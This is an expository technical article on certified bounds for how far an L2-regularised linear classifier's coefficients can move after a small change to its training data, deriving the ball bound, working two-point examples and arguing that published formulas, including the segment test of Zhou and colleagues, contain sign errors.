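# Certified bounds on how far a linear classifier's coefficients can move when a small part of its training data is altered

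## Linear classifiers, altered training data and the question a bound answers

A linear classifier sorts items into two classes by a weighted sum of their features. A spam filter, for example, multiplies each word count in a message by a coefficient, adds up the products, and files the message as spam if the total is positive. Training means choosing the coefficients from examples with known labels. These examples often change later, because a customer withdraws her records, an auditor corrects some labels, new cases arrive, or, occasionally, somebody tampers with the data on purpose. Retraining after such a change would produce slightly different coefficients. Certified bounds limit how different they can be, with less computation than retraining. They use only the old coefficients and the altered examples to compute a region that provably contains the new coefficients.

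### The classifier and its training objective

Write x for the d feature values of an item and w for the d coefficients. The item's score is xᵀw, that is, x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ and so on up to the last feature. The predicted label is +1 if the score is positive and −1 if it is negative. Given n training points (xᵢ, yᵢ), with each label yᵢ equal to +1 or −1, training finds the w that minimises

P(w) = (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(yᵢ, xᵢᵀw) + (λ/2)‖w‖².

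The first term is the average loss, which measures how badly w fits the points. The second term, L2 regularisation, keeps the coefficients small by penalising the squared length of w, and λ > 0 sets its strength. *Quick sensitivity analysis for incremental data modification* (Okumura, Suzuki and Takeuchi, 2015) sets up the problem in this form, and most of what follows builds on it.

Zhou and colleagues, who proposed a refinement of these bounds in 2020, write λ as C, so a larger C in their paper means stronger regularisation. In most software, a larger C means weaker regularisation. The widely used LIBLINEAR package minimises ½‖w‖² plus C times the sum of the losses (Fan, Chang and colleagues, 2008), and the scikit-learn documentation describes regularisation strength as "inversely proportional to C". Dividing the LIBLINEAR objective by Cn gives λ = 1/(Cn). With 10,000 training points, C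 = 1 in LIBLINEAR therefore means λ = 0.0001, which is weak regularisation, whereas C = 1 in the notation of Zhou and colleagues means λ = 1.

Two losses matter here. Both depend only on the margin m = y·xᵀw, which is positive exactly when the classifier gets the point right.

- Squared hinge loss: ℓ = max(0, 1 − m)², with gradient −2y·max(0, 1 − m)·x with respect to w.
- Logistic loss: ℓ = log(1 + e^(−m)), with gradient −y·x/(1 + e^m).

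The first loss gives the L2-SVM, a variant of the support vector machine, and the second gives L2-regularised logistic regression.

| Margin m | Squared hinge loss | Length of its gradient | Logistic loss | Length of its gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 (wrong) | 4 | 4‖x‖ | 1.31 | 0.73‖x‖ |
| 0.5 (right, narrowly) | 0.25 | 1‖x‖ | 0.47 | 0.38‖x‖ |
| 2 (right, clearly) | 0 | 0 | 0.13 | 0.12‖x‖ |

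The logistic gradient is never longer than x. The squared hinge gradient has no such limit, so a single badly misclassified point can shift an L2-SVM much further than it could shift a logistic regression on the same data. The appendix of *Generalized Low-Rank Update* (Hanada, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2023) omits the factor y from the logistic derivative, which gives the gradient the wrong sign for every point labelled −1.

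### Strong convexity and smoothness

All the bounds rest on how sharply the training objective curves. Take a single coefficient, so that the objective is a curve above a line, and pick any point on the curve. Now draw a parabola that touches the curve there, with the same height and the same slope. If the objective is strongly convex with constant λ, the parabola of curvature λ lies on or below the curve everywhere. If the objective is smooth with constant ν, the parabola of curvature ν lies on or above it. The monograph *Convex Optimization* (2014) presents the two properties as just this pair of quadratic limits. With any number of coefficients, and for all u and v, the definitions are

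f(u) ≥ f(v) + ∇f(v)ᵀ(u − v) + (λ/2)‖u − v‖² (strong convexity),

‖∇f(u) − ∇f(v)‖ ≤ ν‖u − v‖ (smoothness).

Suppose the slope at the current point is 2 and the curvature is everywhere between 0.5 and 4. Going downhill, the slope shrinks by at least 0.5 per unit of distance, so it reaches zero within 4 units. It shrinks by at most 4 per unit, so it cannot reach zero in less than half a unit. The minimum therefore lies between 0.5 and 4 units away on the downhill side, and we can establish this without finding the minimum itself. The upper limit relies only on strong convexity. With several coefficients, the same reasoning shows that the minimum lies in a ball whose centre can be computed.

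L2 regularisation makes the training objective strongly convex. Both losses are convex in w, so the average loss is too, and adding (λ/2)‖w‖² makes it strongly convex with constant λ, whatever the data. The minimiser is then unique, so the retrained coefficients are well defined. A common exception occurs when the score includes an intercept (a constant added to every score) that the penalty leaves out. Regularisation then adds no curvature in that coordinate, and Hanada and colleagues (2023) list this case as not strongly convex. Treating the intercept as the coefficient of a constant feature, and penalising it like the others, restores strong convexity.

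Smoothness comes from the loss. The squared hinge loss is smooth with constant 2 as a function of the score, and the logistic loss is smooth with constant 1/4. When the losses are treated as functions of w, these constants are multiplied by ‖x‖². The plain hinge loss, max(0, 1 − m), is not smooth because it has a kink at m = 1.

### Altered data and the cost of retraining

Let w_old be the exact minimiser for the original n_old points. Adding n_A points and removing n_R leaves n_new = n_old + n_A − n_R points, and w_new is the exact minimiser for this new set with the same λ. This also covers replacing a point, which means removing it and adding its substitute, and relabelling a point, which means removing it and adding it back with the opposite label.

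The modification ratio is (n_A + n_R)/n_old. A relabelled point counts twice, once as a removal and once as an addition, so flipping 50 labels among 10,000 gives a ratio of 1%, although only 0.5% of the records have changed.

When the objective averages the losses and λ is held fixed, removing one point can shift an SVM's solution by a tiny amount even if that point has margin above 1, and so has zero loss and zero gradient. After the removal, each remaining loss has weight 1/(n − 1) instead of 1/n, which has the same effect as multiplying λ by (n − 1)/n. Okumura and colleagues remark in a footnote that adding or removing such a point leaves the solution unchanged, which is true when the objective is a sum of losses with a fixed weight C, as in LIBLINEAR. A LIBLINEAR user who keeps C fixed and retrains will therefore not land exactly on w_new, and has to reset C to 1/(λn_new) to reproduce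 it.

*Efficiently Bounding Optimal Solutions after Small Data Modification* (Hanada, Sakuma and colleagues, 2016) points out that computing w_new requires at least one pass through the whole data matrix, even if the solver starts from w_old. That pass takes on the order of n_new·d operations. With a million points, a thousand features and a hundred altered points, it takes about a billion multiplications, whereas reading only the altered points takes about a hundred thousand operations. The question is therefore what one can prove about w_new with an amount of computation that depends only on the altered points.

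A bound can be proved with little computation, even though w_new depends on every point in the new set. The gradient of the old objective is zero at w_old, so the n_old loss gradients there add up to −n_old·λ·w_old. This sum already includes the combined effect of the unaltered points, so only the altered points need a new calculation.

The bounds are a lower and an upper limit on a linear score ηᵀw_new, where w_new is the vector of retrained coefficients and η can be any vector. If η has a 1 in position j and zeros elsewhere, the limits enclose the j-th retrained coefficient. If η is the feature vector of a new item, they enclose the item's score under the retrained classifier.

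### What the answer is used for

The first use of the bound is to decide when to retrain. Hanada and colleagues (2016) suggest fixing a tolerance for the distance between w_old and w_new, and retraining only when the upper bound on that distance reaches it. Until then, the old classifier is certainly within tolerance. A loose bound may trigger unnecessary retraining.

Often people care only about the labels a classifier assigns, not its coefficients. If the lower limit on an item's retrained score is above zero, retraining would label the item +1, and if the upper limit is below zero, −1. Otherwise the label stays unknown. In a toy example with 1,000 training points and five features, Okumura and colleagues followed ten test items. With one or five altered points, the bounds determined all ten labels. With ten altered points, a ratio of 1%, they determined eight. Labels of items close to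 the decision boundary become unknown first, which is appropriate because they are the most likely to flip.

Leave-one-out cross-validation is the most natural use for these bounds. It estimates a classifier's error by removing each training point in turn, retraining on the rest, and checking whether the new classifier labels the missing point correctly. Without a bound, this takes n retrainings for n points. But each removal is a known change to a single point, and only the sign of that point's score matters, so retraining is needed only where the bound leaves the sign undetermined. Using a later bound of the same family on a data set of 6,000 points with λ = 1, Hanada and colleagues (2023) retrained for only 176 points, and the total time fell from over five hours to about twelve minutes. The bound helped less on a set of 200 points with nearly 10,000 features, where each point is a much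 larger share of the data and 86 of the 200 removals still needed retraining.

The bounds can be used to compare values of λ even when they leave some points undecided. The share of points that the bounds show to be misclassified is a lower limit on the leave-one-out error, and that share plus the share of undecided points is an upper limit. Okumura and colleagues drop a candidate value as soon as its lower limit exceeds another candidate's upper limit.

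### Estimates, certified bounds and worst-case bounds

Three kinds of statement about w_new circulate in this literature, and it is easy to take one for another. Suppose 100 of 10,000 points are to go, and the third coefficient is now 0.40. An estimate might be that it will become about 0.42. A certified bound might be that it will lie between 0.39 and 0.45 once these particular 100 points have gone. A worst-case bound might be that it will lie between 0.1 and 0.7 whichever 100 points go. (The numbers are invented, but the order of the widths is typical.)

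A standard estimate takes one step of Newton's method, which replaces the new objective with the quadratic that has the same slope and curvature at w_old and moves to the lowest point of that quadratic. The result is often close, but its error has no guaranteed limit unless someone proves one separately. The step can also take longer than exact retraining. On the 200-point data set, Hanada and colleagues (2023) spent more than an hour preparing the Newton step, which requires inverting a matrix with nearly 10,000 rows, while exact retraining for all 200 removals took under two minutes. Classical sensitivity analysis, which studies how a solution moves under very small changes to the problem, likewise guarantees nothing about the solution after a change of definite size. Okumura and colleagues also call their method "sensitivity analysis", but theirs does come with a guarantee.

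A certified bound for a known change applies to one specific list of additions and removals, so the interval must be recomputed if the list changes. This is not a problem for someone deleting records on request, because they know which records to remove. Someone defending against data poisoning, the deliberate corruption of training data, usually has no such list.

Worst-case bounds come instead from the theory of how well trained models generalise to new data. *Fine-grained Generalization Analysis of Structured Output Prediction* (2021) gives a typical example: for any two data sets of m examples that differ in a single one, the distance between the two regularised minimisers is at most a constant divided by mλ. The constant does not depend on which example changed, so it must be large enough for the swap that moves the minimiser furthest in that setting. A worst-case bound therefore holds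 for every known change of the same size, though it is usually larger than necessary. However, a narrow interval for one known change does not guarantee safety against all changes of that size.

### Origin in safe screening

The technique of enclosing an unknown optimum comes from sparse modelling, where a penalty proportional to the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients makes many of them exactly zero. *Safe Feature Elimination in Sparse Supervised Learning* (El Ghaoui, Viallon and Rabbani, 2010) uses this technique to discard useless features before training. The test for whether a coefficient is zero depends on the solution of the dual, a second optimisation problem paired with the first. That solution is unknown before training, but one can compute a region that must contain it. If a feature passes the test everywhere in the region, it can be safely dropped.

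Okumura and colleagues extended the idea from features to altered training points. Hanada and colleagues (2016) then applied it to changes in single entries of the data matrix and in whole features, and Hanada, Shibagaki and colleagues (2018), in *Efficiently Monitoring Small Data Modification Effect for Large-Scale Learning in Changing Environment*, named the approach "optimal solution bounding". In 2020, Zhou and colleagues proposed cutting away part of the ball. Work in this area continues. *Generalized Kernel Inducing Points by Duality Gap for Dataset Distillation* (2025) uses bounds of this kind to compress training sets, and *Safe Distributionally Robust Feature Selection under Covariate Shift* (2026) uses them to discard features safely when the data in deployment may differ from the training data.

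## The ball that contains the retrained coefficients

The old coefficients minimise the old training objective, so the gradient of that objective is zero at w_old. Once the data change, the gradient at the same place is usually no longer zero. Write P_new for the new objective, and g for its gradient at w_old:

g = (1/n_new) Σᵢ ∇ℓᵢ(w_old) + λw_old,

where the sum runs over the new training set. If g is zero, w_old is still optimal and retraining would change nothing. Otherwise the retrained coefficients lie somewhere downhill from w_old, and Okumura and colleagues prove how far away they can be. Apart from w_old itself, their proof uses only g and λ.

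### Computing g from the altered points

As written, the formula for g takes in all n_new points, but the sum over the old points is already known to be −n_old·λ·w_old. Let D be the sum of the added points' loss gradients minus the sum of the removed points' loss gradients, all taken at w_old. The loss gradients of the new set then add up to −n_old·λ·w_old + D. Dividing by n_new and adding λw_old gives

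g = (D + λ(n_A − n_R)w_old) / n_new.

D is the direct effect of the altered points. The other term comes from averaging the losses over a different number of points, so it is zero when as many points are added as removed, as when labels are corrected.

The formula is simpler if we add the penalty, (λ/2)‖w‖², to each training point's loss. Then g is the sum of the added points' gradients minus the sum of the removed points' gradients, all divided by n_new. A lemma in *Less Noise, Same Certificate* (2026), a paper on removing the influence of deleted records from trained models, gives g in this form.

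Each altered point requires computing one score, xᵀw_old, and adding one multiple of x to a running total. The computation therefore takes on the order of (n_A + n_R)·d operations, regardless of the size of the original training set. The unaltered points don't need to be in memory and may already have been deleted. D includes the gradients of the removed points, so anyone who wants the bound after a deletion request has to compute those gradients before erasing the records.

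### From g to a ball

Apply the strong convexity inequality to P_new, first at w_old, where the gradient is g, and then at w_new, where it is zero:

P_new(w_new) ≥ P_new(w_old) + gᵀ(w_new − w_old) + (λ/2)‖w_new − w_old‖²,

P_new(w_old) ≥ P_new(w_new) + (λ/2)‖w_new − w_old‖².

Adding the two lines cancels the values of the objective, which nobody knows at w_new, and leaves

λ‖w_new − w_old‖² + gᵀ(w_new − w_old) ≤ 0.

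Okumura and colleagues reach the same inequality by a slightly different route, using the convexity of each loss separately and keeping the penalty exact. To see what shape it describes, divide by λ and complete the square, that is, add ‖g‖²/(4λ²) to both sides:

‖w_new − (w_old − g/(2λ))‖² ≤ (‖g‖/(2λ))².

So w_new lies in a ball with centre w_old − g/(2λ) and radius ‖g‖/(2λ). The old coefficients are on its surface. The point directly opposite them, w_old − g/λ, is where the minimum would be if the new objective had curvature exactly λ in every direction. The losses add curvature, so w_new is usually closer to w_old than that point is.

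A simpler bound follows from the same inequality. Since gᵀ(w_new − w_old) is at least −‖g‖·‖w_new − w_old‖, the distance between old and new coefficients is at most ‖g‖/λ. The new coefficients therefore lie in a ball centred on w_old, which has twice the radius of the first ball and contains it. *From Mathematical to Executable Certificates for Machine Unlearning* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses this version for L2-regularised logistic regression, among other models. It requires only an upper limit on the length of g, not its direction, but it makes every interval twice as wide as the first ball does.

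### Limits on coefficients and scores

Over a ball, a linear score ηᵀw is largest at the surface point reached from the centre in the direction of η, and smallest at the point opposite. The retrained score ηᵀw_new therefore lies between

ηᵀw_old − ηᵀg/(2λ) − ‖η‖·‖g‖/(2λ) and ηᵀw_old − ηᵀg/(2λ) + ‖η‖·‖g‖/(2λ).

The width of this interval is ‖η‖·‖g‖/λ. For a single coefficient η has length 1, so every coefficient gets the same width, ‖g‖/λ. Only the position of the interval differs from one coefficient to the next. With three features, λ = 0.1 and g = (0.03, −0.04, 0), the length of g is 0.05 and each width is 0.5:

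| Coefficient | Component of g | Lowest possible change | Highest possible change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | −0.40 | +0.10 |
| 2 | −0.04 | −0.05 | +0.45 |
| 3 | 0 | −0.25 | +0.25 |

The third row might belong to a word that appears in none of the altered messages (assuming as many messages are added as removed). Its coefficient can still move, because the word may often appear alongside words whose coefficients change. But the ball bound allows it to move as far as any other coefficient, and in a data set with thousands of features, that limit is probably far too loose for most coefficients.

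Each interval also contains the old value of its coefficient, because w_old belongs to the ball. The bound can therefore limit how far a coefficient has moved in each direction, and one of those limits may be close to zero, but it cannot show that the coefficient has moved.

Once g is known, computing the limits for all d coefficients takes on the order of d further operations, as does computing the limits for any one score. Deriving a score's limits from the coefficient limits, instead of directly from the ball, makes them looser because the interval's width is then proportional to Σⱼ|ηⱼ| instead of ‖η‖. For an item with a hundred equal features, the interval is ten times as wide. Okumura and colleagues advise against this shortcut for scores but use it for the distance between w_old and w_new. Hanada and colleagues (2016) also use it for the distance, with their own coefficient limits.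 In the three-feature example, the shortcut gives a maximum distance of 0.65, while the ball guarantees a maximum of ‖g‖/λ = 0.5. For the ball bound, the shortcut overstates the maximum distance by a factor of at least √(d + 3)/2, which grows with the number of features and is 5.6 for 123 features. Computing ‖g‖/λ directly is therefore better when the distance is used to decide when to retrain.

### A two-point example

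Take the squared hinge loss, λ = 1, a single feature and no intercept. The training set has two positive points, x = 1 and x = 0.1. For w below 1, the old objective is

½[(1 − w)² + (1 − 0.1w)²] + ½w².

Its derivative is 2.01w − 1.1, so w_old = 1.1/2.01 = 0.547.

Now we remove the point x = 0.1. Its loss gradient at w_old is −2 × 0.1 × (1 − 0.0547) = −0.189. The gradient of a removed point is subtracted, so D = 0.189. With one point removed, none added and one left, g = 0.189 − 0.547 = −0.358. The ball is the interval from w_old = 0.547 to w_old − g/λ = 0.905.

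The example is small enough to retrain by hand. The new objective is (1 − w)² + ½w². Setting its derivative, 3w − 2, to zero gives w_new = 0.667, which is inside the interval. The bound also places the removed point's retrained score between 0.055 and 0.091, so the retrained classifier would label the point correctly.

The coefficient moved by 0.119, a third of the width of the interval. The interval is wider because the bound uses only the curvature 1 that regularisation guarantees, while the new objective has curvature 3 along this stretch. Weaker regularisation makes the mismatch much worse. With λ = 0.1, the same removal takes the coefficient from 0.991 to 0.952, a change of 0.039, while the ball runs from 0.180 to 0.991. This interval is 21 times as wide as the change, because the curvature is 2.1 and the bound uses 0.1. Okumura and colleagues also note that the bounds become very loose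 as λ approaches zero.

### The formula as published

Okumura and colleagues never write g in the statement of their theorem. They use Δs = D/(n_A + n_R), the signed sum of the altered points' gradients divided by the number of altered points, and give the ball as

centre = ((n_old + n_new)/(2n_new))·w_old − ((n_A + n_R)/(2λn_new))·Δs,

radius = ½‖((n_A − n_R)/n_new)·w_old + ((n_A + n_R)/(λn_new))·Δs‖.

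If we replace (n_A + n_R)Δs with D, and n_A − n_R with n_new − n_old, the centre becomes w_old − g/(2λ) and the radius becomes ‖g‖/(2λ). In the two-point example with λ = 1, the centre is 1.5 × 0.547 − 0.5 × 0.189 = 0.726 and the radius is ½ × |−0.547 + 0.189| = 0.179, which gives the same interval as before.

Two formulas derived from the theorem seem to contain sign errors. One is the upper limit for a single coefficient (equation 12b), which has a plus sign in front of the Δs term where the general upper limit (10b) has a minus. The minus must be right, because it follows from the proof and is needed to give every coefficient's range the same width, as the paper says. If the training set holds only x = 0.1 and we add x = 1, again with λ = 1, the coefficient rises from 0.196 to 0.547. The correct upper limit is 0.902, but equation 12b as printed gives 0.098, which is below even the old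 coefficient.

The other apparent error is in the leave-one-out formulas (15a and 15b), where the removed point's gradient has the wrong sign inside the norm. This makes the printed interval wider than necessary for points that the old classifier gets right, but the interval can be too narrow for points it gets wrong. For example, with a positive point x = 1, a negative point x = 0.2 and λ = 1, removing the negative point and retraining gives that point a score of −0.133 (after multiplying by its label), while the printed formula places the score between −0.165 and −0.157. The sign is still correct in this case, and leave-one-out validation needs only the sign. Neither error affects the theorem, and substituting the correct η into the general limits avoids both.

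### Why g and λ allow nothing smaller

The ball is often much larger than the actual change, but no proof that uses only w_old, g and λ can shrink it. Every point inside the ball is the minimizer of some λ-strongly convex function whose gradient at w_old is g, so leaving out any point could mean leaving out w_new.

With one coefficient, a parabola with slope g at w_old and curvature h has its minimum at w_old − g/h. In the example with λ = 1, the minimum is at 0.905 when the curvature is 1 and at 0.667 when it is 3, and it approaches w_old = 0.547 as the curvature grows. Every point of the interval except w_old is therefore the minimum for some curvature of at least λ.

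With several coefficients, pick any point v inside the ball, and set s = w_old − v and r = g − λs. Then define the quadratic

Q(w) = ½(w − v)ᵀH(w − v), with H = λI + r·rᵀ/(rᵀs).

The number rᵀs equals gᵀs − λ‖s‖², which is positive exactly when v is inside the ball. The matrix H therefore has curvature λ in every direction perpendicular to r and more than λ along r, so Q is λ-strongly convex. Its gradient at w_old is Hs = λs + r = g, and its minimum is at v, the chosen point. Q thus satisfies everything the proof assumed about the new objective.

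On the ball's surface, the point opposite w_old is the minimum of a quadratic with curvature λ in all directions, but any other point requires a function with a kink. *Smooth Strongly Convex Interpolation and Exact Worst-case Performance of First-order Methods* (2015) gives necessary and sufficient conditions for a strongly convex function, possibly with kinks, to have given values and gradients at given points. For two points with gradients g and zero, and with the function values left free, those conditions reduce to the inequality for the ball, including its surface.

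This argument does not rule out a smaller region, because a real training objective is a sum of particular losses at particular points, and Q need not be the objective of any actual data set. But establishing a smaller region requires further facts, such as an upper limit on the curvature. The segment test of Zhou and colleagues keeps only part of the ball, so it too must use something beyond g and λ to be valid.

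### What happens when a premise fails

The derivation assumed that w_old is the exact minimiser of the old objective. Solvers stop slightly short of the minimum, leaving a small gradient e, called the residual. The old loss gradients then add up to n_old(e − λw_old), and g gains an extra term, (n_old/n_new)·e. Gradient-based solvers already compute e, and including it makes the bound exact again. If the solver reports only that ‖e‖ ≤ ε, moving both ends of each interval outwards by ‖η‖·(n_old/n_new)·ε/λ keeps the intervals valid.

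The residual can matter a lot when the change is small. In logistic regression on 10,000 points with feature vectors of length 1, the loss gradient of one removed point contributes at most about 0.0001 to the length of g. If the residual also has length 0.0001, a bound that ignores it could be wrong by as much as the whole direct effect of the removal. Okumura and colleagues also prove a version of the ball around any approximate solution, using the full gradient at that solution. Adding whatever gap the solver left corrects the duality-gap bounds of Hanada and colleagues (2016).

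Rounding errors can do similar damage when they accumulate over many deletions. Zhao and colleagues tested this on ridge regression, which fits a linear model with squared error and an L2 penalty. They stored the running sums as 32-bit numbers and checked whether each updated model was within 0.1% of exact retraining. Of 9,000 models, 7,293 were. A check that treated the stored sums as exact passed all of these, but also passed 1,703 models that were outside the tolerance. A check that tracked the rounding errors passed none of those 1,703, although at first it certified only 4,838 of the models within tolerance. With 64-bit numbers, all 9,000 models were within tolerance and the stricter check certified every one, so rounding seems a minor concern at that precision, at least for problems like these.

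A change in λ is easy to accommodate. If the old training used λ_old and retraining would use λ_new, then

g = D/n_new + (λ_new − λ_old·n_old/n_new)·w_old,

and the ball uses λ_new in place of λ. This also covers LIBLINEAR users who keep C fixed. Their λ is 1/(Cn), so the bracket is zero and the diameter of the ball runs from w_old to w_old − C·D.

An unpenalised intercept is more serious. Write u for the change in the penalised coefficients and b for the change in the intercept, and split g in the same way into g_u and g_b. The basic inequality becomes

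λ‖u‖² + g_uᵀu + g_b·b ≤ 0,

with no b² term to keep b small. If g_b is not zero, the region is a paraboloid that stretches to infinity, and the bound limits neither the intercept nor the other coefficients. If g_b is zero, the other coefficients stay in a ball but the intercept can be anything.

Okumura and colleagues also assume a differentiable loss, which excludes the plain hinge loss because of its kink at margin 1. Strong convexity does not require a gradient. Hanada and colleagues (2023) define it with subgradients, which are the slopes of all the straight lines (or planes) that touch the function at a point without rising above it. But the kink makes D difficult to compute, because the hinge loss has many subgradients there, −t·y·x for every t between 0 and 1, and the old optimality condition holds only for particular values of t. This problem arises often, since points with margin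 exactly 1 are common in a trained SVM.

A wrong choice of t can make the bound false. For example, with the plain hinge loss, λ = 0.25 and two positive points, x = 1 and x = 0, the old coefficient is 1, which puts the first point exactly at the kink. Removing that point changes the coefficient to 0. If a program sets the gradient at the kink to zero, it gets g = −0.25 and a ball from 1 to 2, which doesn't contain 0. The optimality condition requires t = 0.5, which gives g = 0.25 and a ball from 0 to 1. Solvers that work on the dual problem supply the right values of t, since these are the dual variables up to scaling. With these values, the ball bound also holds for the ordinary SVM. The duality-gap bounds of Hanada and colleagues (2016) cover that case directly.

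The bound also assumes that the unaltered points keep the same feature values. Many pipelines rescale each feature by its mean and spread over the training set, or weight words by how many documents contain them. If retraining recomputes those figures, removing a single record slightly shifts the feature values of all the others. Unless the old scaling is kept, every point counts as altered, and computing the bound takes as much computation as a pass through the whole data set.

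## The segment test and the error in its derivation

Finding a valid region smaller than the ball requires some fact about the new objective besides g and λ. *Tighter Bound Estimation of Sensitivity Analysis for Incremental and Decremental Data Modification* (Zhou et al., 2020) uses the new objective's slope at a second point, w_C. The slope gives the downhill direction at w_C, and w_new must lie on the downhill side of a plane through that point. Cutting the ball along this plane leaves a segment, and the segment test computes its limits on coefficients and scores over the segment instead of the whole ball. According to the abstract, the new bounds are tighter than those of existing methods and take less computation.

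The idea is valid, but the printed formulas implement it incorrectly. An approximation and a sign error put the plane at an angle unrelated to the slope at w_C, so the resulting interval can fail to contain the retrained coefficient.

### How convexity gives a half-space

A convex function lies on or above each of its tangent planes. For the new objective and any point w_C, this means

P_new(w_new) ≥ P_new(w_C) + ∇P_new(w_C)ᵀ(w_new − w_C).

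Since w_new is the minimiser, P_new(w_new) is at most P_new(w_C). Therefore

∇P_new(w_C)ᵀ(w_new − w_C) ≤ 0.

The points that satisfy this inequality form a half-space, which is everything on one side of a plane. With a single coefficient, the inequality shows whether the minimum is to the left or right of w_C.

At w_C = w_old the gradient is g, which we already have, but the resulting half-space excludes none of the ball. Every point w of the ball satisfies gᵀ(w − w_old) ≤ −λ‖w − w_old‖² ≤ 0, so the whole ball lies in the half-space, and the bounding plane touches it only at w_old. To cut off part of the ball, we need the gradient at another point.

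The two-point example from the last section shows how much a good cut could narrow the interval that contains the minimum. There the ball is the interval from 0.547 to 0.905, w_new is 0.667, and the slope of the new objective is 3w − 2. At w = 0.7 the slope is 0.1, so the minimum must be to the left, and the interval shrinks to 0.547–0.700, less than half its original width.

### Region tests in lasso screening

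The combination of a ball and a half-space comes from safe screening for the lasso, a sparse regression method. *Screening Tests for Lasso Problems* (Xiang, Wang and Ramadge, 2014) surveys the subject. A region test drops a feature b if |bᵀθ| < 1 for every θ in a region guaranteed to contain the dual solution, so shrinking the region never reduces the number of features dropped.

The lasso literature calls the region a dome when it is a ball cut by one half-space. *Beyond GAP screening for Lasso by exploiting new dual cutting half-spaces* (2022) describes dome tests as slightly more complex to implement than ball tests, but potentially much more effective. Xiang and colleagues also work out the test for a ball cut by two half-spaces, whose formula has four cases instead of the dome test's two.

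Valid half-spaces are easy to find in the lasso because its dual problem has constraints. The dual solution must satisfy bᵀθ ≤ 1 for every feature b, and each of these inequalities defines a half-space. A known solution at another regularisation strength gives one more. The dual solution is the point nearest to a target among all points that satisfy the constraints, and only the target depends on the regularisation strength. All the points that satisfy the constraints, including the new solution, therefore lie on one side of the plane that passes through the old solution at right angles to the line between the old solution and the old target.

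Retraining a linear classifier provides no comparable source for a half-space for w, because the coefficients are unconstrained and w_old was optimal for the objective on the original data. The half-space has to come from a gradient of the objective on the altered data.

### The largest and smallest score over a segment

Let c = w_old − g/(2λ) be the centre of the ball and R = ‖g‖/(2λ) its radius. Let a be the gradient at w_C divided by its length, so that the half-space is aᵀ(w − w_C) ≤ 0. Let h = aᵀ(c − w_C) be the signed distance from the plane to the centre, which is positive if the cut discards the centre and negative if it keeps it.

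The largest value of ηᵀw over the segment is

- ηᵀc + R‖η‖, if aᵀη ≤ −(h/R)‖η‖;
- ηᵀc − h·aᵀη + √(R² − h²)·√(‖η‖² − (aᵀη)²), otherwise.

The smallest value is

- ηᵀc − R‖η‖, if aᵀη ≥ (h/R)‖η‖;
- ηᵀc − h·aᵀη − √(R² − h²)·√(‖η‖² − (aᵀη)²), otherwise.

The shorter expressions apply when the ball's highest or lowest point remains after the cut, so the limit is unchanged. When the cut removes that point, the extreme value is on the rim where the plane meets the sphere. The longer expressions follow from the rim's centre, c − ha, and its radius, √(R² − h²). These formulas, equations 44 and 45 in Zhou and colleagues' paper, agree with the dome formula of Xiang and colleagues. They are correct for any ball and half-space that intersect, so the error is entirely in the choice of a.

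Even a valid cut may barely narrow the intervals for individual coefficients. For coefficient j, aᵀη is the j-th component of a. If a is spread evenly over 100 features, each component is 0.1 in size, and a plane through the centre of the ball narrows each coefficient's interval by only 0.25%, even though it removes half of the ball's volume. If the component is zero, that plane doesn't narrow the interval at all. Halving the interval in that case would require a plane 0.87R from the centre, with the centre on the discarded side. A half-space narrows the interval much more for a score whose η points in nearly the same direction as a.

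### Where the derivation fails

Zhou and colleagues choose w_C = w_old − g/λ, the point of the ball directly opposite w_old. The gradient there is

∇P_new(w_C) = (1/n_new) Σᵢ ∇ℓᵢ(w_C) + λw_C,

with the sum running over the new training set. At w_old, the optimality of the old coefficients supplies most of this sum for free. At w_C it supplies nothing, and computing the sum takes a pass through all the data. To avoid the pass, equation 37 replaces each loss gradient at w_C with the gradient of the same loss at w_old. The final formulas make no allowance for the error this introduces.

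The replacement removes the very information that the half-space needs. By the definition of g, the average loss gradient at w_old is g − λw_old. The approximated gradient at w_C is therefore

(g − λw_old) + λ(w_old − g/λ) = 0.

This vector is zero for any data, any λ and any alteration. It therefore has no direction, and the half-space inequality becomes 0 ≤ 0, which every w satisfies.

Suppose we replace every loss with its tangent plane at w_old and keep the penalty unchanged. The simplified objective has curvature exactly λ, and its minimum is at w_C. Using the old loss gradients at w_C gives the slope of this objective at its minimum, which is why the result is zero.

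The paper still obtains a plane, because of a sign error. Write S_A and S_R for the sums of the added and the removed points' loss gradients, all at w_old. The loss gradients of the new training set at w_old add up to

−n_old·λ·w_old + S_A − S_R.

Equations 33 and 36 have +S_R in place of −S_R. Everything else still cancels, and what remains of the approximated gradient is

(2/n_new)·S_R.

So the printed plane is perpendicular to the summed gradient of the removed points. But these points are no longer in the training set, and the new objective doesn't contain their losses. For a single removed point (x, y), the gradient of either loss is a negative multiple of y·x, so the printed half-space requires

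y·xᵀw_new ≥ y·xᵀw_C.

In other words, the retrained classifier would have to fit the deleted point at least as well as w_C does, but the training objective does not enforce this.

If the alteration only adds points, S_R is zero and the formula divides zero by zero. The same happens with the squared hinge loss when every removed point has a margin of at least 1. If the alteration adds some points and removes others, the added points do not affect the angle of the plane.

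Choosing a different w_C doesn't fix the approximation. With the correct sign, the approximated gradient at any point w_C is g + λ(w_C − w_old), which depends only on w_old, g, λ and the chosen point. Every point inside the ball can be the minimum of some strongly convex function that has gradient g at w_old, so a plane computed from these quantities alone either removes nothing from the inside of the ball or removes points where the minimum could be. At w_C = 0.7 in the two-point example, the approximated slope is −0.205, but the true slope is 0.1. The approximation would keep 0.700–0.905 and discard the part that contains w_new.

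### The counterexample

In the two-point example with λ = 1, removing x = 0.1 gives a ball with centre c = 0.726 and radius R = 0.179. The end of the ball opposite w_old is w_C = 0.905, and the removed point's gradient is S_R = −0.189.

The printed gradient at w_C is 2 × (−0.189) = −0.378, so a = −1. The true gradient is 3 × 0.905 − 2 = 0.716, which has the opposite sign. With a = −1, h is −(0.726 − 0.905) = 0.179. This equals R, so the square root √(R² − h²) is zero and both limits for the coefficient equal 0.726 + 0.179 = 0.905.

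The printed formulas therefore place the retrained coefficient at exactly 0.905, with a width of zero. Retraining gives 0.667.

| Region | Lower limit | Upper limit | Contains 0.667? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball | 0.547 | 0.905 | Yes |
| Segment as printed | 0.905 | 0.905 | No |
| Segment with the sign corrected (no cut) | 0.547 | 0.905 | Yes |
| Segment with the exact gradient at 0.905 | 0.547 | 0.905 | Yes |
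| Segment with the exact gradient at 0.7 | 0.547 | 0.700 | Yes |

The printed formulas fail in the same way for logistic regression. With the same two points and λ, w_old is 0.244 and the ball runs from that value to 0.439. The formulas give 0.439 for both limits, but w_new is 0.401.

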